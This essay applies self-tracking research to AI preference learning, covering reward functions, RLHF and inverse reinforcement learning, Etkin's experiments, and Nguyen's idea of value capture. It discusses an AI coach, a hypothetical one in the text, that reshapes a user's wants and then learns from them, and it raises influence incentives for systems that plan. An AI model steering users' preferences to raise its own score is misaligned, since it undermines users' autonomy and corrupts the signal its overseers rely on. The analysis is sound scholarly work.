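# What self-tracking research shows about machines that learn preferences and change them

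## People who measure themselves and machines that learn what people want

Self-tracking, which enthusiasts also call the quantified self, means regularly recording numbers about one's own body or behavior, such as steps, sleep or calories. Preference learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a program estimates what a person wants from what the person does, chooses or says, and then acts on the estimate. Very little published work joins the two subjects, but they share a difficulty. Counting steps can change what people want, and later counts then partly reflect wants that the counting helped to produce. Similarly, a program that advises or entertains people can learn from preferences it helped to shape. Applying findings about self-tracking to these programs requires inferences, some much safer than others.

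### What trackers record and what they show

Most self-tracking devices are worn on the wrist. A typical smartwatch contains an accelerometer, which registers movement, and an optical sensor, which shines light into the skin and detects changes in blood volume. Software infers steps from acceleration, and its sleep estimates may combine movement, heart rate, time of night and assumptions about behavior. Lepley, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, describe a chain from sensor to signal to algorithm to the thing the number is supposed to represent, and then to a decision. "Readiness" and "recovery" scores come from proprietary models that users and researchers often cannot inspect. Lepley and colleagues find better support for using such numbers to follow one person's trend than for using them as precise measurements. Each number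 is a metric, meaning it stands for something a person cares about, as steps do for fitness and a sleep score does for rest.

Devices then attach targets to the metrics. The Apple Watch draws three rings, for standing, moving and exercising, and Apple gives the goal as completing each ring every day. A streak is the number of days in a row that the wearer has met the goal. An early manual for the watch, kept on ManualsOnline, describes a notice every Monday that covered the past week's achievements and let the wearer adjust the daily movement goal, with suggestions based on previous performance. So even that simple device contained a small loop, in which last week's walking helped set a target meant to change this week's.

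Newer devices do more calculation before they give advice. *Linking Attainment of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Physical Activity Recommendations with Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* describes how the Whoop band does this. Each morning, its software combines the night's heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, the breathing rate and a sleep score into a Recovery score. It uses that score to recommend a level of Strain, which measures the day's load on the heart from 0 to 21. It recommends more Strain after a better night.

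Some researchers now use machine learning to try to improve a score of this kind. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology*, the protocol for a trial in Mexico City, uses Samsung's sleep score as its main outcome, partly because it is the number users "see and seek to optimize". The protocol acknowledges that nobody has validated the composite score against laboratory sleep recordings, and adds a sleep-quality questionnaire as a check.

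These devices are now common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 37% of US adults own a smartwatch, based on a February survey of 5,119 people. Pew's *About one-in-five Americans use a smart watch or fitness tracker* (2020) reported 21%, though for a differently worded question. Hajek and König's *Current use of specific wearables and factors that would motivate future use* (2026) found that 34.8% of 2,591 adults in Germany used at least one wearable device, most often a smartwatch.

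### How a program infers what someone wants

A preference is a person's ranking of options, whether shown in choices or stated. Programs usually represent preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to outcomes the person wants more. A program can then search for the actions that score best. The rule is hard to write by hand because few people could list everything they care about and say how much each thing matters, so researchers try to infer it from evidence.

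One kind of evidence is choice. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and works backward to a reward function that would explain it. People do not always pick what they like best, so the method needs a model of error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is

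P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]).

Here E[U(c)] is the expected value of the choice to the person, and β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random; as β grows they approach perfection. Suppose someone decides each evening between a walk and the sofa, and β is 1. If the walk is worth one unit more, the formula predicts a walk on about 73% of evenings. An observer runs this in reverse: 73 walks in 100 evenings imply a gap of about one unit. (A gap of half a unit with β = 2 would leave the same record, so the observer has to assume something about β.)

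Ratings are another source of information about what people want, and the main one for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers the reward model scores highly. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or article, mostly rely on engagement instead, and treat a click as a sign that the item was rewarding.

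None of these signals is a clean measure of what people care about. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in chatbot answers with how they then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey hadn't covered, such as length and formatting, were associated with high ratings at least as strongly as textual signs of the qualities it had covered. People who said they valued a quality did favor models that others perceived as strong on it, so their stated priorities were related to their preferences. But a system trained only on the ratings would also have learned about length and formatting.

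Nearly all of these methods also assume that preferences don't change. RLHF fixes its signal when people give their judgments, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), and the finished model keeps following those judgments. Most such systems learn one reward model from many people's pooled judgments, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person already acts almost optimally and in the same way throughout. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues drop that assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). They study someone who is still learning what they like, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. Even in their model, though, the viewer's true reward function stays fixed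 while the viewer learns more about it.

The assumption that preferences are fixed persists because it is convenient. If it holds, each new observation improves the same estimate, and "the best action" has a single meaning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what happens when it doesn't. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. More data about Alice would not settle which instruction to follow, because the question is whether the assistant should serve her earlier preferences or her later ones.

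### A walker and a coach

A hypothetical walker goes out most evenings for pleasure, for health, and for the company of a neighbor who often comes along. The walker then installs a coach, a program that receives only a step count. The coach chooses what to display (a total, a goal, a streak) and when to send a prompt, and its reward function scores steps. Its data therefore leave out pleasure and company, and reflect health only as far as steps measure it.

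Their dealings run in a loop with four stages:

1. **The coach observes.** It logs about 6,000 steps on most evenings and 3,000 on Thursdays, when the walker and the neighbor keep stopping to talk.
2. **It infers.** The program's estimate is that the walker wants to cover a good distance and that something gets in the way on Thursdays.
3. **It acts.** It displays a goal of 7,000 steps and sends a prompt on Thursday afternoon.
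4. **It observes a person it has altered.** The walker takes a faster route that Thursday, alone, and reaches 7,000. The program files this as further evidence of what the walker wants, and the next round starts from there.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, build a loop of this general kind into a mathematical model. Let V be a person's position on some scale of values and M an assistant's estimate of it. At each step the estimate moves toward the person by a fraction λ of the gap between them, and the person moves toward the estimate by a fraction α:

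M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t))

The full model adds friends, experience of the world and random exploration. If we leave those out, set both fractions to 0.2, and start the person at 0 and the estimate at 1, the gap shrinks by 40% at every step and the two converge on 0.5. The estimate ends up correct, but half of the original error disappeared because the person moved. The pull α is an assumption, not a measurement. The imagined assistant also reads V directly, which a coach with a step counter can't do.

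### Four things that can change

Suppose that after three months the walker averages 8,000 steps. We can tell from the record only that the walker's behavior has changed. The reason may be a new belief, right or wrong, that the extra 2,000 steps do a great deal for the heart. The walker may also enjoy walking more, because the longer route turned out to be lovely, or less, because the walk has become a chore that keeps the streak alive. Or the walker's values may have changed, so that a slow evening with the neighbor now counts as a poor one because the step total was low. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a number taking over a person's reasoning in this way.

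A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge their own preferences. Preferences can therefore change while values stay the same. Someone who learns that hills are good for the heart will start to prefer hills because they still value their health.

Real users report several of these changes at once. Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026), in *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, interviewed 17 regular exercisers who wore a Whoop band or an Oura ring. One had replaced training with a day of yoga, walking and an early night, and was delighted by the next morning's score. Another described seeing a readiness score of 80 and checking her belief about her own body by asking whether the score matched how she felt. A third used to open the app first thing in the morning and grew anxious about the number, then learned to put off looking. It is harder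 to say whether anyone's values had changed. The participant who said that with numbers "you can make a game out of it" might have acquired a new aim or found a livelier way to pursue an old one, and we cannot tell which from a single interview.

Formal work tends to combine things that these interviews distinguish. Carroll and colleagues use one variable for a person's whole "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This is mathematically convenient, but correcting a false belief and instilling a craving can then look the same. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The walker's wish to sit down tonight and the wish to be someone who walks belong to different layers, and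 a prompt can strengthen one against the other.

### How far the comparison goes

Trackers and preference-learning systems are most alike in their feedback. Both respond repeatedly to what the same person just did, and both work from a signal much narrower than the person's reasons for doing it. Measuring something can also change it. Kanwal and Tran review decades of experiments in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or set a price, and they conclude that eliciting a preference is already an intervention in it. That conclusion seems safe to extend to the readings on a wrist tracker.

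The users are also willing in both cases. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes people opting in and consenting to share their data. Of the Germans without a wearable in Hajek and König's survey, 27.2% said that having health data as an incentive to live more healthily would motivate them to use one. Because people choose to use trackers, and some want to be changed by them, trackers are a better guide to AI assistants, which people also seek out, than studies of advertising or propaganda would be.

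The comparison is much weaker on planning. An ordinary step counter applies the same rule regardless of its effect on the wearer. It has no model of how the wearer will respond, and it does not search for the display that yields the most steps. Studies of such devices therefore cannot show whether a system that does search would score better by changing what people want, which is the problem of influence incentives. Products are moving closer to this kind of planning. *Google Health Coach is coming to New Zealand* (Charlston, 2026) announced an AI coach designed to adapt to personal health goals, and Google describes it as helping users set weekly targets and a personalized plan. Planning a user's exercise is still far from planning how to change their preferences.

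People can also take a tracker off, and many do. Discover magazine reports that older and less active users are more likely to stop using them. Those who remain are not typical. In the German survey, 44% of people who did more than four hours of sport a week used a wearable, compared with 25% of those who did none. Findings about long-term wearers therefore come from people whom tracking suits. AI systems may be harder to give up. Pew Research Center reports that 24% of US adults use chatbots daily and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. A person who wanted to stop might have to change how they work or look things up.

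Trackers and recommender systems also differ in who interprets the data. A tracker influences the wearer through a number that the wearer can see, interpret and dispute. A recommender system changes what appears next without showing the user its estimate. The walker's coach combines the two approaches, since the walker can see the step goal but not the rule that chose Thursday afternoon for the prompt.

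## What tracking does to behavior and to enjoyment

Trackers get people to move more. The size of the increase depends on who wears the device and what help comes with it, and evidence on how long it lasts is limited. It is less clear whether people enjoy the extra movement, because the long trials mostly measure steps and the experiments that measure enjoyment mostly last a few minutes.

### How much more people walk, and for how long

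The best evidence comes from randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets a tracker, and from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* (Hamdani, Saragiotto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 trials with 4,148 people aged 60 or over who had a chronic condition, such as diabetes, lung disease or the effects of a stroke. Near the end of the programs, people with trackers walked 1,671 steps a day more than people who received little or no help. About a year after the programs ended, the difference was 1,838 steps a day. Hamdani and colleagues treat 775 steps as the smallest difference that matters clinically, so both gains look substantial.

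Both figures are less certain than they look. The first comes from 37 trials with widely varying results, and Hamdani and colleagues rate its certainty as very low. They rate the second as moderately certain, but it rests on six trials, and the results at six months and at two years were unclear. The tracker was the main treatment in only 14 of the 44 trials. In the others, it was part of a larger program, which could include counseling or remote monitoring.

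A device seems to do less on its own. *From data to action*, a 2026 paper that tabulates earlier reviews, cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which programs that added counseling and goal-setting had effects about 50% larger than those of the device alone. Zeng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity*, reviewed 17 trials of programs that worked mainly through websites, with some apps and wearables. At the end of these programs, participants were more active than the comparison groups by 0.14 standard deviations. This effect is small: if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the program would be more active about 54% of the time.

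Zeng and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happened after the scheduled program ended. At the longest follow-up in each trial, which ranged from several weeks to a year, the effect was 0.13. The analysis found no clear decline over the months. Although the figure of 0.14 just reaches statistical significance and 0.13 just misses it, the two are almost identical, so the difference in significance doesn't show that the gain disappears. The bigger problem is that many trials did not make clear whether participants still had the website, app or tracker during follow-up. The pooled result therefore doesn't show what people do once they stop tracking.

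Other reviews find that the gain shrinks over time. *Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function*, a meta-analysis of trials with older adults, puts the effect on daily steps at 0.58 standard deviations right after the program and 0.23 at a short-term follow-up. The first figure comes from 15 trials and the second from only four, so part of the drop may come from comparing different trials. *Effects of the '10,000 Steps Duesseldorf' intervention promoting physical activity* cites a pooled analysis of 28 trials in which trackers added 1,358 steps a day in studies lasting up to 12 weeks, and roughly half that in longer ones. Patient Care Online's *Physical activity trackers umbrella analysis finds significant positive impact on walking* is more optimistic, reporting smaller but still significant effects on step counts up to four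 years later.

A tracker probably adds between several hundred and 1,700 steps a day in the first few months, with larger gains for people who are ill and also get other help. The gain often shrinks later, though not in every review.

Long studies also lose the participants they most need to hear from. *Physical Activity Monitoring Using Wearable Devices in Young Adults*, an analysis of a six-month pilot trial, describes a steep fall in how much participants wore their Fitbits, even though the researchers gave out gift cards for completing questionnaires. Measured activity held steady, but the measurements came only from people still wearing the device, which the paper acknowledges may explain the result.

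### Counting while people color, walk and read

Step counts don't measure what the walking was like. Jordan Etkin, a marketing professor at Duke University, studied this in *The hidden cost of personal quantification* (2016), which reports six experiments with about 900 people. She suspected that counting could weaken intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because the activity itself is rewarding, even when nobody offered a prize or set a target.

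In the simplest experiment, 105 students had ten minutes to color shapes. As they worked, Etkin told some of them how many shapes they had finished. According to *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, these students finished more shapes than the others but enjoyed the coloring less and colored less creatively. The count measured only how many shapes they finished, not how creatively they colored them.

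The next two experiments studied counting outside the laboratory over a day. In one, 95 students recorded their thoughts while walking. Etkin offered some of them a working pedometer, which all but four agreed to wear, and asked them to check it regularly. The rest wore a pedometer with its display taped shut and believed they were testing its comfort. The students who could see their step counts walked farther but enjoyed walking less, even though they had chosen to wear the device.

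The cover story about comfort mattered because it gave Etkin's control group less reason to think about steps, and people who know that a device is counting their steps tend to walk more. In an earlier comparison, 50 volunteers first wore a sealed pedometer that the researchers described as a "body posture monitor", then an open one whose readings they wrote down each day. Their average rose from 9,541 steps to 11,385. BYU Marriott's *Wearing a pedometer—even if you don't look at it—may boost step counts* describes an experiment with 90 people in which knowing about the tracking was enough to raise step counts. Trials that give the comparison group a visible but sealed counter may therefore understate how much tracking changes behavior.

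Etkin's instruction to check the pedometer may have been a flaw, since being told to keep looking could itself be annoying. So in a version with 100 people, she told some of those with working displays to look only if they wanted to. Of these, 71% later said they had checked regularly anyway. Again, people who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed it less. They also said that walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and less satisfied at the end of the day. That is a broad effect for one day with a pedometer, and it most needs replicating of all Etkin's results.

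Two experiments tested how tracking people's reading affects their reading afterward. In the first, 236 adults read for eight minutes, some with a running page count, and then for two more minutes with no count for anyone. Those who had seen the count read less in the final two minutes. In the second, 66 people read for eight minutes, and half could see how much they had read by moving the cursor to a corner of the screen. This half read more pages but were less likely to continue when Etkin gave everyone the choice.

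The count may have made reading less fun. But people who have just read more pages in the same eight minutes may also be more tired, or may feel that they have done enough, and either would make them stop sooner without changing how much they like to read.

### Why a count might spoil a pleasure

Etkin's explanation is that a count draws attention to output. Augustin's *Consequences of Measuring* quotes Etkin as writing that measurement can "make enjoyable activities feel more like work". For example, someone absorbed in a story may start to focus on how many pages they have read if they are watching a page counter.

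Etkin's work extends a long line of research on rewards by removing the reward and keeping only the number. In an early experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, people who were paid for solving puzzles later spent less time on puzzles when they were free to do as they liked. Payment that did not depend on solving puzzles had no such effect. Cherubini, Villalobos-Zuñiga and colleagues (2020), in *The Unexpected Downside of Paying or Sending Messages to People*, trace the usual explanation to self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own. A reward that feels controlling weakens that feeling. Psychologists still disagree about how general this effect is. Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that some meta-analyses support it, while others conclude that rewards can increase interest, enjoyment and even creativity.

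A page counter might lower enjoyment simply by distracting people. To test this in the 236-person experiment, Etkin asked some readers to hold an eight-digit number in memory while they read. They read less but did not report enjoying it any less, which is good evidence against the idea that any extra demand on attention spoils reading. It is weaker support for Etkin's own explanation, that counting pages makes reading feel like work. A page count can also make readers worry that they are reading too slowly, which could lower enjoyment even if reading doesn't feel like work, and the digit task doesn't rule this out.

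If counting harms an activity by making it feel like work, it should do little harm to an activity that already feels like work. Etkin tested this explanation more directly with 310 readers. She told some that the reading was fun, told others that it was useful and educational, and told the rest nothing about it. Some people in each group could see how many pages they had read. Consistent with this explanation, seeing the count lowered enjoyment among people who expected fun and those who had been told nothing, but not among those who expected to learn something.

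The effect of counting an activity depends on why the person does it. If Etkin's result for reading also holds for walking (which is a guess, though a reasonable one), a step count threatens the hypothetical walker's pleasure more than their interest in health. The coach can't detect whether the walker is out for pleasure or for health on a given evening.

### Payments, messages and a missing tracker

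Coaching apps do more than count steps. In the best long study of how the extras affect motivation, Cherubini and colleagues used phones to track 208 people for ten months, with three months of baseline measurement, four of treatment and three of follow-up. Participants had a goal of 10,000 steps a day and were randomly assigned to receive a fixed payment, a lottery with a cash prize, or informative messages. None of the three changed how much people walked. Intrinsic motivation, measured with a standard questionnaire, fell and remained lower during follow-up.

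Money is often suspected of undermining motivation, so the result for the messages is more surprising. Most app designers would expect a note about the benefits of walking to do no harm. But every participant received one of the three treatments, so the study can't show how motivation would have changed over ten months of step tracking alone. The daily goal may also have caused some of the harm.

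In both cases, step counts were a poor guide to motivation. People in Etkin's experiments walked more but enjoyed it less, while people in this one walked the same amount but cared less about walking for its own sake, a change that step counts alone would not have shown.

Regular users can also come to rely on the device. In *I track, therefore I walk* (2019), Christiane Attig and Thomas Franke surveyed people who already wore activity trackers and found that some felt less motivated to be active when the tracker wasn't available. This fits Etkin's finding that people read less once the page count was gone. But a survey can't show that the tracker weakened a motivation they already had, because other causes could lead to the same behavior. Some of these people may never have much liked exercise, and the tracker may have been what got them started. Others may still enjoy walking but hate to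 take steps that won't count toward a goal.

### When counting does no harm, or helps

Jin, Halvari and colleagues (2020), in *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, argue that the counts did harm in Etkin's tasks because the tasks were easy. Anybody can color a shape, so people learn nothing about their ability from a running total of colored shapes. But they can learn from a running total of solved riddles that they are better at riddles than they thought, and feeling competent usually makes a task more enjoyable. In three experiments, the first of which gave 222 American adults six minutes of riddles, tracking raised perceived competence, enjoyment and a sense of energy more for women than for men.

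Jin and colleagues expected this difference because women more often underestimate themselves and so have more to gain from an accurate count. When they prompted women to overestimate their abilities beforehand, the benefit shrank, which suggests that it came from the information in the count. The result concerns a difference between women and men, so it does not show that tracking makes hard tasks more enjoyable for everyone. Jin and colleagues class walking as relatively effortless and running as challenging, so on their account a count could make a run more enjoyable and a walk less so.

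The conclusions people draw from a number can affect them even when the number is false. In an experiment with 162 people, researchers showed some participants their true step counts and others counts that were too low or too high. Those who saw true counts came to regard their activity as more adequate and healthier, ate better and reported better mental health. Compared with them, people who saw falsely low counts thought their activity less adequate, ate less healthily and felt worse. A coach that chooses which total or goal to display therefore has some influence over how its users feel about themselves, apart from how much they walk.

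Counting can also turn a dull task into a game. *A Numbers Game* examines a garment factory in India that had fitted some workstations with electronic tags to count each worker's output in real time. Aruna Ranganathan noticed the tags in 2014, spent several months at the plant and then analyzed years of factory records, according to *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business. Counting raised productivity on simple tasks, where workers made a game of their numbers, but lowered it on complex tasks. *A Numbers Game* attributes the drop to workers losing motivation because the count missed too much of what their work involved.

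Etkin's concern that tracking turns play into work hardly applies to these workers, who were already doing a job. Their results are still relevant to step counting because they show that it matters how well a number fits the activity. A brisk walk around the park for exercise is like the simple task, and steps measure it well. A slow evening walk with a neighbor is more like the complex task, and steps measure it poorly. Being discouraged by a poor measure is still a milder problem than value capture, in which a person adopts the number as the goal.

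Small design choices also seem to matter. In *How to Conquer One's Weaker Self*, Gimpel, Nüske and Regal (2021) released a habit-tracking app and randomly assigned users to one of two versions. One version let users move a planned run to another day. In the other, users who ran on a different day had to add a new activity and mark the planned one as not done. Users who could move activities reported feeling better, whether or not they used the option. The measure was crude (users picked one of five emoji after logging each activity), but the result fits the theory that people dislike feeling controlled.

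Across the wider literature, the average link between tracking and well-being is positive but small. Jain, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-quantification and consumer well-being*, pooled 31 results covering 14,578 people and found a correlation of 0.15, which means that tracking accounts for about 2% of the variation in well-being. The results varied so much across studies that the average describes few of them. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who feel well are keener to measure themselves. Jain and colleagues found weaker links in student samples, which matters here because Etkin relied heavily on students.

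### From eight minutes to several years

Flora and Brown, Etkin's most direct critics, object that Etkin paid the participants, that the tasks were short, and that nearly all the enjoyment ratings fell between neutral and barely interesting. They argue that people who love an activity behave differently. They surveyed 34 keen cyclists at a training camp in Mallorca and a triathlon club in Ohio. All but two used a bike computer, and on average they said it made cycling more enjoyable. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is the maximum, the average rating was 4.9 in Mallorca and 6.0 in Ohio.

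The survey is too weak to support Flora and Brown's statement that it "refutes" the claim that counting undermines enjoyment. It was conducted at a training camp, and anyone who had stopped enjoying cycling because of the numbers was unlikely to be there. Triathletes also race, so speed is part of the point for them. The objection about payment is also weaker than it looks. If Etkin's participants had regarded the reading as a paid chore, Etkin's own results imply that the page count would not have affected their enjoyment. It did, which suggests that they enjoyed the reading at least a little.

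Flora and Brown's argument about the size of the effects is stronger. They note that in several of the experiments, the difference between groups was smaller than one standard deviation of the ratings within each group, and in some it was smaller than half of one. With a difference of half a standard deviation, a random person from the counted group would have enjoyed the activity more than a random person from the uncounted group in about 36% of cases. Samples of around 100 also tend to exaggerate effects, because a simple comparison between two halves of such a sample reaches statistical significance only if the observed difference is about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Any smaller true effect is therefore either overestimated or missed. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the six experiments.

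Participants were randomly assigned to see a count or not, so the experiments establish that a number alone can make people do more of something and enjoy it less. The effect appeared with coloring, walking and reading, which makes a fluke less likely. The experiments can't show what happens over months or years. The effect might fade as the novelty wears off and people stop looking at the count. It might also grow, since real trackers add goals, streaks and reminders that Etkin's page counter lacked, and Cherubini and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about such additions.

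The long trials offer limited reassurance. Hamdani and colleagues found that trackers had small or unclear effects on quality of life and mental health, which is evidence against large and lasting harm. But the participants were older people with chronic illnesses, who had good medical reasons to walk, and general questions about depression or health don't measure whether someone still enjoys walking.

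People's choices about what to track probably protect their enjoyment to some extent. Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, used surveys, experiments and web data, with 8,101 observations or participants in total, and found that people prefer to track behavior they consider important and within their control. Much of what people track is therefore likely to resemble the reading that Etkin described as useful, where counting did not reduce enjoyment. However, the students who chose to wear a pedometer still enjoyed their walks less, so this protection seems limited. Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, found that people expected to be more motivated if they would receive quantified feedback, but did not study its long-term effect.

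Even the modest finding is a problem for a program like the walker's coach, though applying it to a machine requires a short inference. Etkin's students walked farther and enjoyed it less, so a program that took extra steps as a sign of extra enjoyment would have moved its estimate in the wrong direction within a day. The claim that a coach reduces its users' love of walking over several years goes much further. Supporting it would require enjoyment ratings from long-term wearers and from similar people randomly assigned to go without a tracker, and none of these studies has both.

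## Value capture: when a number takes the place of a value

Value capture is a change in what people want from an activity, or in how they judge whether they got it. It differs from a loss of enjoyment, since people who come to enjoy walking less may still want everything from it that they wanted before. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) introduces the idea with a story about a relative who took a long European vacation with two old friends, John and Shelley. The couple wore Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't yet met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about, and no device tracked how often they went to the opera.

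The story illustrates the idea but is poor evidence for it, because it is secondhand and the couple may have disliked opera and used a step goal as an excuse.

### Three conditions

Nguyen's definition has three parts:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. The person's surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified, standardized or numerical one.
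3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in the relevant part of life.

The third condition requires that the number become the person's main source of reasons for acting and that they use it exactly as they found it. A person can meet this condition whether or not they agreed to do so. Groups can meet the conditions too. For example, a philosophy department that prizes curiosity may still make its daily decisions by student evaluation scores.

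99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about Nguyen's 2026 book of the same name, describes two understandable reasons people accept such numbers. Deciding that one measurable thing matters is a relief for someone who has to weigh time with the children against hobbies and email. A number also makes a person easy to understand. Nguyen gets odd looks at dinner parties for spending his free time on yo-yo tricks, but if he had a record to beat, people would understand the hobby in seconds.

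### Proxies, incentives and Goodhart's law

A person can pursue a number without value capture if they treat it as a proxy and keep checking whether it serves their fuller value. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel good in his body and to lose the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. That is too vague to act on during a busy day, so he adopts a step goal. After a few months he asks whether he is happier and whether his body works better, and he keeps, changes or drops the goal accordingly.

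Responding to incentives also differs from value capture. When *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools, schools that fell in the ranking lost donations and applicants, so administrators had to chase it even if they thought it foolish. According to research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which Nguyen draws on, many prospective students treated the highest-ranked school as the best one and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education. If donations no longer depended on the ranking, administrators could ignore it, but these students would still care about it.

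Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. It describes a change in the measure, whereas value capture is a change in the person. 99% Invisible gives an example of Goodhart's law from New York, where the city began to judge police precincts by arrests made and cases closed. At first the numbers exposed corruption and bias. Then officers learned to improve them by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. An officer could do this without caring about the closure rate for its own sake. Value capture can also happen while the measure stays accurate, as John and Shelley's step counts may have been.

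### Wholesale capture and application capture

In wholesale capture, people come to describe their values differently. Someone who chose a career for joy now cares only about the money, and would say so. In application capture, people describe their values as they did before, but use the metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. Nguyen's example is an academic who still names truth and understanding as core values, but judges each article by its citations and the rank of the journal, and writes more articles like the ones that scored well.

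Application capture leaves people's stated values unchanged because they use the metric only to apply those values. Words such as "truth" and "health" are too general to settle whether a particular article or evening was a success, so people need a more specific standard, and the metric provides one. After a year with the coach, the hypothetical walker might sincerely say that walking is about pleasure, health and company. The same walker might also say that Thursday's stroll with the neighbor went badly because it was only 3,000 steps.

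A questionnaire about the walker's values would show no change, and a program that asked its users what they care about and took the answers at face value wouldn't detect one either. This inference is fairly safe because it follows from the definition, but it doesn't tell us how often a program would have such a user.

Application capture and a proxy under review look much alike from the outside, because in both cases the user names the same values and aims at the same number. They differ in whether the user ever checks the number against the value and acts on the result. People can also drift from one to the other. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

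### What capture costs someone who chose it

An earlier version of Nguyen's paper argued that value capture violates autonomy. He dropped that argument because so many of our values come from other people even when we are at our most autonomous. His published argument is about fit, and it has four premises:

1. People live better when their particular values suit their temperament and circumstances.
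2. They find such values by trying them out and adjusting them in light of how life then goes.
3. Institutions design metrics for their own purposes, and users can't adjust them.
4. Someone whose reasoning a metric dominates takes it as given and stops adjusting.

If all four are true, value capture tends to leave people with values that fit them badly, and choosing the metric themselves doesn't improve the fit.

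The first two premises come from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who treats interest and engagement as signs that a value fits, and boredom as a sign that it doesn't. Nguyen's rock climbing illustrates this. At first he tried to climb harder and harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. When he started looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them delicately, his trips left him happy and restored.

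This is plausible, but the signals can mislead. Nguyen stresses that scores are pleasant in themselves because they offer the clear goals and visible success of a game. A long streak may therefore feel like a good life, so the person may not notice a bad fit that they would otherwise have felt. That doesn't always happen, since Etkin's pedometer wearers reported enjoying their walks less on the same day they were counting their steps.

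For the third premise, Nguyen draws on historical work about why large organizations prefer crude measures. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only locals could say how big it should be. Acres leave out these local differences, so a distant official can administer them. Step counts are similar. The usual target of 10,000 steps isn't tailored to individuals either. As Open Forum's *The five follies of fitness tracking* (2026) points out, it comes from a marketing slogan for a 1960s Japanese pedometer.

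Still, the premise is too strong for trackers. Users can't change what their device counts as a step, but most can change the goal. A coach that set a different goal for each person would address more of Nguyen's complaint if it adjusted the goal to how the person's life was going. The walker's coach couldn't do that, because it receives only a step count and could adjust the goal only to how much the person walks. This extension to machines is an inference, and it applies only to programs that receive similarly narrow data.

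The fourth premise is partly true by definition, since Nguyen doesn't count it as capture if the person adapts the metric. The practical question is whether people get stuck, and Nguyen's own career suggests that they can, for a while. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he describes becoming obsessed with journal and department rankings, and writing philosophy that bored him in order to climb them. The boredom eventually led him to give up on the rankings, as Millgram's theory predicts. By then, according to 99% Invisible, he had spent ten years in the profession and nearly quit.

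The argument shows that people lose something through value capture, though not that the loss is always too great, and Nguyen doesn't claim that it is. He compares capture to outsourcing, which trades fit for efficiency. He thinks a shared number can be worth that loss for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but he finds it much harder to see what people gain by all pursuing the same definition of fitness.

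### Wanting to be pushed, borrowing values and being distracted

Many people buy trackers because they want to be pushed. Nguyen replies that consent doesn't change the content of what they accept. He compares it to clicking "agree" on a software license, where people can only accept or refuse the whole package. He is right that choosing a number doesn't make it fit the person who chose it. But he compares someone who tries to raise their step count with someone who has tried running, lifting and climbing and found what suits them. For many buyers, the realistic alternative is not exercising. A badly fitting reason to exercise may be better for them than none, and they may adapt it later.

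Another objection is that everyone borrows values, from parents, friends and religions. Nguyen agrees, but says the difference is whether people then adapt them. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly what she did. This makes capture a matter of degree, because nobody adapts everything they borrow. Nguyen's short definition of capture is adopting an outside value without adapting it. That includes, for example, a nun who keeps her order's rule exactly as written, though few people would say she has lost anything by it. His longer definition excludes her only if the rule isn't a simplified version of what she cares about.

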